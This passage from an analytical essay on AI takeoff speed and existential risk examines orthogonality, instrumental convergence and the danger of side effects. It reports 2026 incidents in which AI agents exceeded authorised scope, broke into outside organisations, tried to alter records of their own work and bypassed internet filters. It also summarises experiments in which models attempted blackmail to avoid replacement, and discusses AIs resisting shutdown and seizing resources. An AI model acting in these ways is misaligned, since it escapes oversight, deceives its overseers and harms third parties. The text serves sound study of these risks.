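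*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a tenfold pace by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In that timeline, the United States drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a very different course, "filled with far more risks".

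The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought, meetings and elections stay at their old speed. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. Forethought compares the mismatch to living through the century at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Ord sees the same imbalance within AI development, where work on capabilities could speed up more than safety research, deliberation inside the companies and public understanding.

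Superintelligent advisers might make up for some of the lost time, if people could trust them, but Forethought argues that some opportunities will pass before such advisers exist. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and the politicians and executives in charge when a takeoff begins will probably still be in charge when it ends. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources from superintelligence over a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them.

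### The warnings of 2026

A warning from an earlier AI system helps only if someone notices it, traces it to its source and stops the system, and if the repair still works on the next, more capable version. The usual argument for expecting such warnings is that, with gradual progress, clumsy systems should misbehave and get caught before skilful ones do, so their developers can change the training before they build anything more dangerous. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

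Several incidents in 2026 tested how quickly people could respond. In July, some of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

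On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

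| Incident | When the agents acted | When others found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest to disclosure |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Three days to disclosure, seven to identification |
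| Agent in an OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | Five days at most to disclosure |

OpenAI and Anthropic did respond by pausing some of their training. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

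After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

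These events were very clear warnings, and they count against the strongest form of the one-attempt premise. AI systems acted without permission in the real world, people found out, and the developers stopped some of their most valuable work. No system was capable enough to turn its first serious breach into a permanent escape. What the agents' conduct implies about side effects is a separate question.

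The incidents are much less reassuring about how quickly people can respond. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended, and Hugging Face raised the alarm first. A machine that thought a hundred times faster than people could do almost two years of human thinking in that week. The first round of pauses did not prevent the next breach, which came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. A more capable system might also have succeeded in altering its records, leaving investigators with less evidence.

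Pauses may become harder to agree to as progress speeds up. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company that paused for two weeks would miss what now takes twenty weeks, enough to lose the lead to a rival that kept going. The companies' willingness to stop in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they would stop in the middle of a takeoff.

### Preparing before the window closes

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Its more than twenty signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They consider one possible enough to prepare for, though they do not claim it is certain. They warn that once it begins, "the window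 for action may close".

One argument is that governments make policy too slowly to keep up with AI. Another is that people would become less able to respond as AI does more of the research, because human researchers would lose the opportunity to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. An AI with a bad goal could then corrupt the training of its successors. On this view, governments should work out their measures in advance and put them into effect as the evidence comes in.

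The paper makes three main recommendations.

- **Find out what is happening inside the companies.** Developers use their most advanced systems internally first, and current reporting rules don't properly cover that use. Governments should consider requiring standard figures on how much research AI does, how fast progress is, and what incidents occur. They could also require independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.
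- **Develop ways to slow or direct the process.** Companies might have to meet safety conditions before they continue, or keep increases in capability below a set limit over a given period. Data centres could prepare to pause particular AI research jobs. Riskier tests would take place on networks with no outside connection, and countries would develop methods to verify that everyone is keeping to an agreement.
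- **Get ready for the effects.** Governments need emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, and safe ways to use AI in their own decisions. They also need legal limits on their own use of AI, since an intelligence explosion could let one state, company or branch of government overpower the others.

Nearly all of this depends on having months or years to act, so it would do little against the takeoff of weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's table. It is better suited to what happened in 2026. For example, a rule requiring OpenAI to run its July test on a network with no outside connection would have addressed the breach without relying on anyone to notice it in time.

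Such powers also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours, and that delay would postpone medical treatments and other benefits. They do not say how much evidence should trigger a slowdown. They leave even a precise definition of when an intelligence explosion has begun to future research, although governments would need something like one to know when to activate their plans.

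## Why intelligence was not expected to bring concern for people

The time people have to respond would matter much less if a superintelligence were certain to care about them. Many transhumanists of the 1990s expected this, because they thought a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky believed it so firmly that he planned his life around it. His reasons for abandoning the belief are still central to the usual case for the fourth step of the extinction argument, the indifferent goal.

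### "Supermorality"

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his earlier mistake of assuming that a superintelligence would be moral. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces the mistake to his parents, who told him that experience and maturity counted for more than intelligence. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When he learned of the Singularity in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. Someone then asked how he could tell that a superintelligence would be moral, and he took the question as more of the same prejudice against intelligence. He reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody can explain a moral puzzle such as the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

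In a December 2004 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky still held that intelligence in humans has something to do with morality and emotional maturity. His mistake had been to assume the same of AI. A clever person who thinks hard about ethics already has sympathy and guilt to draw on, but a machine might have neither.

By 1997 he had an argument that looked formal. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), though he warns that he doesn't trust his memory of the details. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same amount, c. The expected value of building a superintelligence is then

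p × (value of building it if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × c

The expected values of building and not building a superintelligence both include the same term for the possibility that life has no meaning, so the term cancels and we can act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find that meaning, so we need a superintelligence to tell us what it is. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must believe either that doing so is right or that nothing is right, in which case building it can't be wrong.

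The cancellation is valid, but the argument leaves out two possibilities. There may be no purpose that every mind has to accept, while people still care very much whether they live and so do not value the outcomes equally. There may also be a moral truth that a machine fully understands but has no inclination to act on. Yudkowsky missed both because he thought that any mind that understood what it should do would be moved to do it.

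### The case for hurrying

The Extropians debated the practical consequences in March 1999. They called a superintelligent being a "Power". Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He supported his case for speed with these dates.

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| War fought with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes a Power | 2006 | 2020 |
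| A human being becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 |

Yudkowsky's realistic dates put the war at least five years before the AI. Two months earlier, he had predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He expected well-meaning researchers to release their results and someone to turn the Earth into "grey goo", a mass of machines that consume everything to make copies of themselves.

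A list member called den Otter disagreed, and thought a Power, or superintelligence, would be more dangerous than nanotechnology. In his view, nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, while a Power would have everyone completely at its mercy. He wanted to settle on Mars and to delay the Singularity by almost any means until he could become a Power himself.

Yudkowsky replied that if AI Powers turned out to be hostile, Powers that had once been human would almost certainly be hostile too. In that case, he argued, only the first person to become a Power would survive, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter would have at most a one in a hundred chance of winning. Yudkowsky preferred gambling on a Power's benevolence to facing "ravenous goo". He concluded that people should create an AI Power as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely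 it was to be hostile.

This case for hurrying holds even if the AI is unlikely to be benevolent, as long as it offers better odds than a world without it. It also assumes that the extra time would not improve the AI's goals. On the same day, Yudkowsky wrote to another member, Lee Daniel Crocker, that with enough superintelligence the two of them would arrive "at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". He acknowledged that even advanced Powers might be sensitive to where they started, but he worried more about an early one running amok.

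A calculation with invented numbers shows how this assumption affects the choice between hurrying and waiting. Suppose a hurried AI has a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, a carefully designed one has a 60 per cent chance, and humanity has a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal war in the years that the careful design takes. Waiting then gives an 18 per cent chance of a good outcome (0.3 × 0.6), which is better than the 10 per cent from hurrying, even though war is more likely than not. If every superintelligence ends up with the same values, both designs are equally likely to be benevolent and waiting only adds danger.

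Yudkowsky's plans at the time followed from the assumption. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and he imagined a huge open-source project to build the AI. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls wanting any superintelligence at all, by any method that seemed like it might work, and preferably by every method at once.

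### From backup plan to reversal

Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die either way. People with such preferences would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. To remove the conflict, he began working out a fallback morality that programmers could build into the AI in case superintelligences did not derive their motives from pure logic.

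*Creating Friendly AI* came out of this work in 2001. In it, Yudkowsky treated friendliness as something programmers have to design, but he kept part of his old hope, that the AI would correct their mistakes. Ideally, people would come to trust its philosophy more than that of its programmers. He now thought the AI would need the beginnings of human moral judgement from its designers before it could correct them.

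He had given up the belief that AI couldn't be dangerous, but his strategy changed much less. The Institute still planned to start writing code as soon as it had the money. He later thought the backup plan had made it too easy to admit his error a little at a time. He could concede a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without stopping to reconsider what he was doing.

Yudkowsky's final break came around 2002, though he isn't sure of the year. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces it to a science fiction story he was trying to write about a physical device that forces a chosen outcome to happen. The device had no mind, but like human intelligence and natural selection, it pushed the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

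An AI of this kind has a model that predicts the results of its possible actions and a utility function that scores those results, and it picks the action with the best score. With a different utility function, the same model and selection process will lead to a different future. Yudkowsky then re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that, to the extent that it made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy that nothing would ever use.

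He gave up the premise that "right" means whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to do. He still believed in morality and still thought intelligence was the most powerful force there is, but he no longer expected a mind to be moral just because it was intelligent.

Yudkowsky's answer to the race also changed. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on making it friendly first would lose to someone less careful and its work would make no difference. Yudkowsky replied that AI researchers who said this wanted to press ahead without understanding even the basic problems. Legg's argument is the same as the 1999 case, except that rival laboratories replace a nanotechnology war,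 and it does not depend on believing that superintelligence is benevolent.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the new view its standard name, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where you can move along one without moving along the other. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

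The simplest argument for the thesis uses the machine described above. Suppose a superintelligent planner has the goal of curing diseases. It can also work out how to make as many paperclips as possible, because that depends on facts about metals, factories and markets. A second machine that differs only in how it scores outcomes could carry out the paperclip plan for its own sake, without needing further facts or making an error of reasoning.

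Another argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, learning more facts can't by itself give a machine a new final goal. Bostrom thought the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, because a machine could perhaps be extremely good at planning without forming those beliefs.

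The "almost" is needed because a very simple system can't hold a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Also, not all minds are planners with a fixed score. Roko, a commenter on Yudkowsky's account of his awakening, pointed out that people don't behave like this, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become such planners. Yudkowsky agreed about people. The paperclip machine is still possible, but the objection makes it a worse guide to what engineers will build.

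The thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though people often read more into it. It doesn't show that a dangerous combination is likely. Some writers add that most possible goals give no weight to people. This is plausible, but it would make indifference likely only if developers chose goals at random. They choose training methods and test the results, so the chance of a bad goal depends on how well those methods and tests work.

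If the thesis is true, a developer can't rely on a machine becoming kind merely because it has become clever. The extinction argument still needs a reason to think developers will fail to make the machine kind, and a reason why a harmless-sounding goal would be dangerous. The usual reason for the danger is the subgoals that many different final goals share.

### Could a machine reason its way to morality?

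Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Many of them expect a sufficiently rational mind to discover these truths and act on them. David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) contrasts Hume's view with Immanuel Kant's on this question. If morality follows from reason itself, as Kant held, then a machine far more rational than we are might also be far more moral. Chalmers did not count on this. He also considered how designers could give AI systems good values, and he suggested first studying the systems inside sealed virtual worlds.

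Moral realism would protect people only if a superintelligence found the moral truth, was moved by it, and found that it favours keeping people alive. Realists have the strongest case for the first of these conditions. *Creating Friendly AI* gives an example that shows the limits of that case. On an imaginary planet, two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a clever machine could settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. But the facts settle it only because the factions share that final goal, and the same facts would not persuade a machine that didn't care about accidents.

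A Kantian can answer that a machine which understands why accidents are bad and still doesn't mind them is not fully rational. That may be the correct use of the word "rational", but the extinction argument requires only a machine that predicts and plans extremely well. A machine could be irrational in Kant's sense and still build better factories than we do. To block the argument, the Kantian has to show that an agent can't plan well without moral motivation. The existence of intelligent, successful criminals is evidence against this, at least among humans.

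A better version of the objection starts from the fact that people do change their deepest aims by thinking. Some of the largest changes, such as the rejection of slavery, look like moral discoveries. A mind open-ended enough to reinvent science might re-examine its own goals too. The usual reply is that people who changed their aims this way relied on sympathy and a sense of fairness they already had. I know of no experiment that could settle whether reflection would have the same effect on a mind that began without them.

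Moral truth might not favour us in any case. In his 1997 argument, Yudkowsky allowed that wiping out humanity could be right. Den Otter said he would ignore objective morality if it required him to die.

### Values learned from human text

The early authors mostly imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine. Developers now train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. To predict what people write, a model has to represent what they love, fear and disapprove of. On this view, it starts out much closer to human values than a goal picked from all possible goals would be.

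A system could understand what people value without valuing it, just as a skilled con artist understands his victims without caring about them. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that training closes this gap. A review in The Spectator quotes their claim that "You don't get what you train for" and their description of a superintelligence as an alien mind with a psychology unlike anything that evolved in humans. Their prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, but researchers have tested today's models for signs of it.

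Some results favour the optimists. *Values in the Wild* (Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined several hundred thousand conversations between Claude and its users. Claude mostly expressed helpful and considerate values, and it sometimes resisted users who wanted something harmful. However, these conversations were ordinary use, where the model gives up nothing by being kind, and the values it expressed reflect its training as an assistant as well as the human text it learned from.

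Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily such behaviour can change in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The training had nothing to do with ethics or people's place in the world. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions on other subjects about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class.

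The experiment is evidence against the view that human text makes good values secure, but it doesn't fit the picture of an alien mind very well either. The model seems to have treated sneaky code as something a bad person would write, and then behaved like a bad person in general. It could do this only because it had learned a fairly human idea of what bad people are like. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

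Human text also contains human vices. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models handle e-mail at invented companies. In one test, the e-mails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use. Still, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then attempted it anyway.

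OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had also learned from human writing, yet in 2026 they broke into real organisations that had nothing to do with their tests. A growing part of training rewards models for completing tasks, whether or not success requires any consideration for others. If this kind of training comes to dominate, the values in human writing could matter less, and good behaviour in today's models would be a weaker guide to how their successors will behave.

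The evidence suggests that complete indifference to people is less likely in systems built this way than early writers assumed, but it gives much weaker support for the idea that concern for people would hold up under pressure. For training on human text to make a system safe, that concern would have to survive further training, conflict with the system's task and a large increase in power. The experiments of 2025 already found cases where it did not survive the first two.

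## How a harmless goal could lead to lethal side effects

An AI that is indifferent to people still needs a reason to do something that kills them. In the best-known illustration, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. More computers would help the AI search for a proof, so it turns the solar system into computers, killing everyone.

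Writers usually credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but the evidence is second-hand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and in that version the AI consumes only the Earth. An old LessWrong entry names Minsky as a possible source. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described a version he called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, in which the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to do as much computation as possible.

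### Two routes to the catastrophe

Yudkowsky thought an AI could arrive at this plan in two ways. In one, it has a good final goal (he wrote "supergoal"), such as carrying out people's requests without harming them. It adopts the subgoal of proving the hypothesis because someone asked for a proof, then pursues it in a way that defeats the final goal, killing everyone, including the person who asked. Yudkowsky called this a "subgoal stomp" and compared it to putting on your shoes before your socks. It can happen if the AI doesn't look far enough ahead or knows too little to foresee the results.

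He thought fairly simple checks would help. No AI has enough computing power to trace every consequence of every action, so it must recognise which actions need closer examination. People know at once that dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window needs more care than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could begin by estimating how many grams of matter its plan would affect, and a plan to rebuild the solar system would fail that check immediately.

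Yudkowsky also expected programmers to get plenty of warning of this kind of failure. A subgoal stomp is a blunder by the AI's own standards, so the AI has a reason to find the cause and fix it. Blunders should become rarer as intelligence grows, and an AI clever enough to convert the solar system should notice that doing so is unfriendly. He also expected small blunders to come well before large ones. He guessed that programmers would see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged the AI's friendliness, and several dozen blatant catastrophic failures before one that escaped notice. He described an exception in which a young AI makes an error that destroys its goal system when it cannot yet find the error but can already hide the problem from its programmers.

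In the other route, the programmers make proving the hypothesis the AI's final goal. The AI then makes no mistake by its own standards when it converts the solar system into computers, so none of these reassurances apply. More intelligence only makes it better at acquiring computers. While it is weak, it does mathematics, and an observer couldn't tell it apart from a well-designed AI with the same assignment.

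Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI this final goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". A person wants a proof so that somebody can read it, and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. That context is lost when a programmer gives an AI a final goal that people value only as a means. But he noticed that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of the same error, such as making some desired behaviour unconditional so that the AI could find no loophole. He replied that this removes the context the AI needs to understand what they meant.

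Developers no longer have to be very foolish to make this error, because they can put a means in the place of an end without deciding to. For example, when they reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, they care about the tests only as a means to working software, but the reward depends on the tests. This doesn't prove that the model will adopt passing tests as its final goal.

### Subgoals that many goals share

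The AI in the example seeks computers only because they help with the proof. Computers would also help an AI cure diseases, forecast the weather or win at chess. Yudkowsky called such aims convergent subgoals, because AIs with very different final goals would arrive at them without being programmed to.

His main example was becoming more effective. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if the future contains a capable agent that shares the goal. Staying alive and getting smarter are simple ways to ensure this, but the AI needn't care about itself. If a more capable machine with exactly the same goal arrived from another star, the AI could leave the work to that machine. The AI would therefore try to survive because doing so served its goal, without needing anything like a fear of death.

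He considered some of these subgoals dangerous and others, such as curiosity and self-improvement, useful to a friendly AI. He wanted designers to avoid building an AI that protects its current goals from all change, because such an AI could never correct its programmers' mistakes. He also listed the "destructive conversion of human bodies into computronium" as a convergent subgoal, since it would help achieve almost any goal that benefits from massive computing power.

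Some final goals give an AI no lasting reason to survive. An AI whose final goal is to shut itself down has no use for survival, and one with a "once-off" goal, which nothing can undo after it has been achieved, has no reason to continue existing afterwards. Proving a theorem is an example, because a proven theorem stays proven. If the Riemann hypothesis turned out to have a short proof that an ordinary data centre could find, the AI might print it and stop. The catastrophe requires a proof so hard to find that the AI expands before it succeeds, or an AI that goes on checking its answer. Bostrom made the second point in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, so it can always find some use for more computers.

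Yudkowsky did not consider convergent subgoals a fatal problem in 2001. He reasoned that an AI pursues a subgoal only because it serves a larger goal, so an AI that cares about people will reject a subgoal that would kill them. He used the idea mainly to predict what an AI would do after its friendliness had failed.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that harmless goals do not make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain "drives". He meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, not urges or feelings.

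Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation, derives the drives from the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Better algorithms would improve all its future games, so it tries to improve itself. It protects its goal, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess. It resists being switched off, because it could then win no more games. Space, time, matter and energy would all help it play, so it tries to acquire them. It has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process, and Omohundro said it would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

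He also thought that blocking one of these drives directly would achieve little. If designers lock the robot out of its own code, it treats the lock as another problem to solve. If they make it averse to changing itself, it might build a separate machine and improve that one.

Yudkowsky and Omohundro agreed that careful design could prevent the harm, so their disagreement is smaller than it seems. They differed on what would happen if nobody took special care. Omohundro expected the dangerous behaviour by default, and most later writers followed him. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and presented it alongside the orthogonality thesis.

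### From the giant calculator to paperclips

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, brought the mathematical example to an academic audience. In his version, programmers mistakenly turn a subgoal into a final goal, which is Yudkowsky's second route. The machine then turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question in the process. Bostrom cited an earlier draft of Yudkowsky's work for further analysis. He ranked the sudden disasters that could end intelligent life roughly by how probable he thought they were, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

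A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He presented this as a possible result of a well-meaning team's mistake in designing the goal system.

Making paperclips is in one respect a better illustration than finding a proof, because the goal has no natural end and one more paperclip would always be better. The example is also deliberately dull. The wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the goal is very unlikely to be chosen in reality and stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Readers can therefore see the goal's effect without being distracted by whether the goal is good. Noble goals can have lethal side effects too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an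 AI with the goal of curing cancer, which might kidnap people to experiment on or cover the living world with robotic laboratories.

Yudkowsky gave the idea its most famous form in his 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, where he wrote that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but people are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own goal.

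A malicious AI would use resources to hurt people, and would hunt down survivors even if they were no use to it and in nobody's way. An indifferent AI would make no effort to hurt people or to spare them. It would kill them only if their deaths resulted from a plan that served its goal, so the outcome depends on what the goal requires. This is also why these writers did not picture a war of revenge. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war.

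### What the last unit is worth

An AI that could use the whole solar system wouldn't necessarily do so. Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to assume that a powerful intelligence will do something just because it can. Anyone arguing that side effects could cause human extinction has to explain why an AI that already has plenty of resources would want more.

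A small calculation gives the explanation. Suppose that 100 units of resources exist and that an AI cares only about completing one task. If it devotes x units to the task, its chance of success is

1 − exp(−x/10)

Each further unit removes about a tenth of the remaining chance of failure.

| Units given to the task | Chance of success | Gain from the last of those units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
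| 10 | 0.632 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.0007 |
| 90 | 0.99988 | 0.000013 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.000005 |

The hundredth unit is worth about a twenty-thousandth as much as the first. The task looks finished to a person long before that, but a maximiser picks whichever plan scores highest, and using 100 units scores higher than using 99. It will take the last unit unless something else in its goal outweighs a gain of 0.000005. Yudkowsky had already made this point in words, arguing that the benefit of converting the whole solar system might be extremely small, but conversion is still desirable to an AI whose goal gives no weight to how things are now.

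Suppose people need the last ten units to live. Taking them raises the AI's chance of success by about 0.00008, so the AI takes them and everyone dies. Even slight concern for people could prevent this, if the AI valued their survival at more than 0.00008 on the same scale.

On the same numbers, an AI that already holds 90 units has nearly completed its goal, so trying to seize the last ten is worthwhile only if the chance that the attempt leads people to destroy it before it completes the task is below about 1 in 13,000. An AI that was stronger than us but not that secure would have good reason to leave our ten units alone. An AI with an open-ended goal, such as making paperclips, is much more dangerous because each unit yields as many paperclips as the one before. With 90 units, it would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of losing everything to get the last ten.

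Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test the general claim. In their simplest example, the universe consists of regions with equal numbers of bits. Each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, and it can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in every region except one, where we can imagine people live. It is indifferent to what happens in that region.

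If the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the people's region has bits, every optimal plan burns all the people's bits, or all but one. The people's region doesn't affect the AI's score, so the AI gains nothing by preserving it. It could instead burn any bit left there to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere, or to avoid burning a useful bit.

Their more general theorem covers any AI of this type that is indifferent to some region. If the AI can take resources from the region without using up more than it gets, and those resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes something from the region. The theorem doesn't establish that the AI takes everything or that anyone living there dies. Those outcomes depend on how much the AI can use and how much people need.

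The two researchers say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. The model is useful because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit. It assumes that the AI knows the effects of all its actions, that its goal adds up scores for separate regions, and that it always finds the best plan. Under those assumptions, the AI has no reason to spare the Earth just because space contains far more energy, since it can take both. Someone who expects it to leave people alone has to show that taking their resources would use up more than it yields.

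### Three ways to die

Retellings of the argument often run together three causes of death.

One way the AI could kill people is by destroying their surroundings. Its machines might block the sunlight, overheat the air or cover the farmland, leaving people unable to survive. This could happen even if the AI had no use for people's bodies and no hostility towards them.

The AI could also kill people by using them as material, which is what the line about atoms describes. Human bodies contain carbon, water and chemical energy, and an AI that takes apart everything within reach would take them apart too.

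A superintelligence might also remove people as a threat, because they could switch it off, change its goal or build a rival. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes a passage in which Omohundro writes that a chess robot that expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it will want to stop the roboticist permanently.

Any of these deaths is a side effect if the AI's plan would still work had everybody survived. For example, if its factories overheated the planet but people lived on in cooled shelters, the AI would lose nothing. Death from ruined surroundings is therefore a side effect in the strict sense, since the AI never aims at it.

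Death by dismantling is a borderline case. The AI intends to take the body apart to use its atoms, but it doesn't intend the death, since the plan would work just as well if the person could survive without them. By the strict definition the death is still a side effect, though most people would hesitate to call it one when the dismantling was deliberate.

An AI that killed people because they were a threat would be killing them as a means to its goal, not as a side effect, since its plan would fail if they survived with their power to interfere. It would still need no hatred. It would intend to defeat them, but not necessarily to kill them, because other means might work. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. It would presumably choose whichever method was most reliable and used the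 fewest resources.

These causes also operate at different stages. People are most threatening to an AI while they can still stop it. Once it is far more powerful than they are, it has much less reason to remove them as a threat, unless they might build another superintelligence. The danger to their surroundings and bodies grows with the AI's power, because a weak system can't rearrange a planet. An AI with a modest goal might never need the Earth's matter but still see people as a threat for as long as its work lasted. Evidence that AIs resist shutdown therefore supports the fear of deliberate removal much more directly than the fear of extinction through side effects.

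### Are real systems maximisers?

The calculation and the theorems describe an AI that pursues one fixed goal as far as possible. Critics object that nobody builds AI like that. In his 2003 paper with the paperclip example, Bostrom conceded that humans have competing drives, desires and ideals, and may have no top goal at all. He thought a superintelligence might differ, and he recommended giving it one clear top goal, because a friendly AI built that way would have a reason to stay friendly. This early proposal for making AI safe uses the same design that makes the paperclip maker so dangerous.

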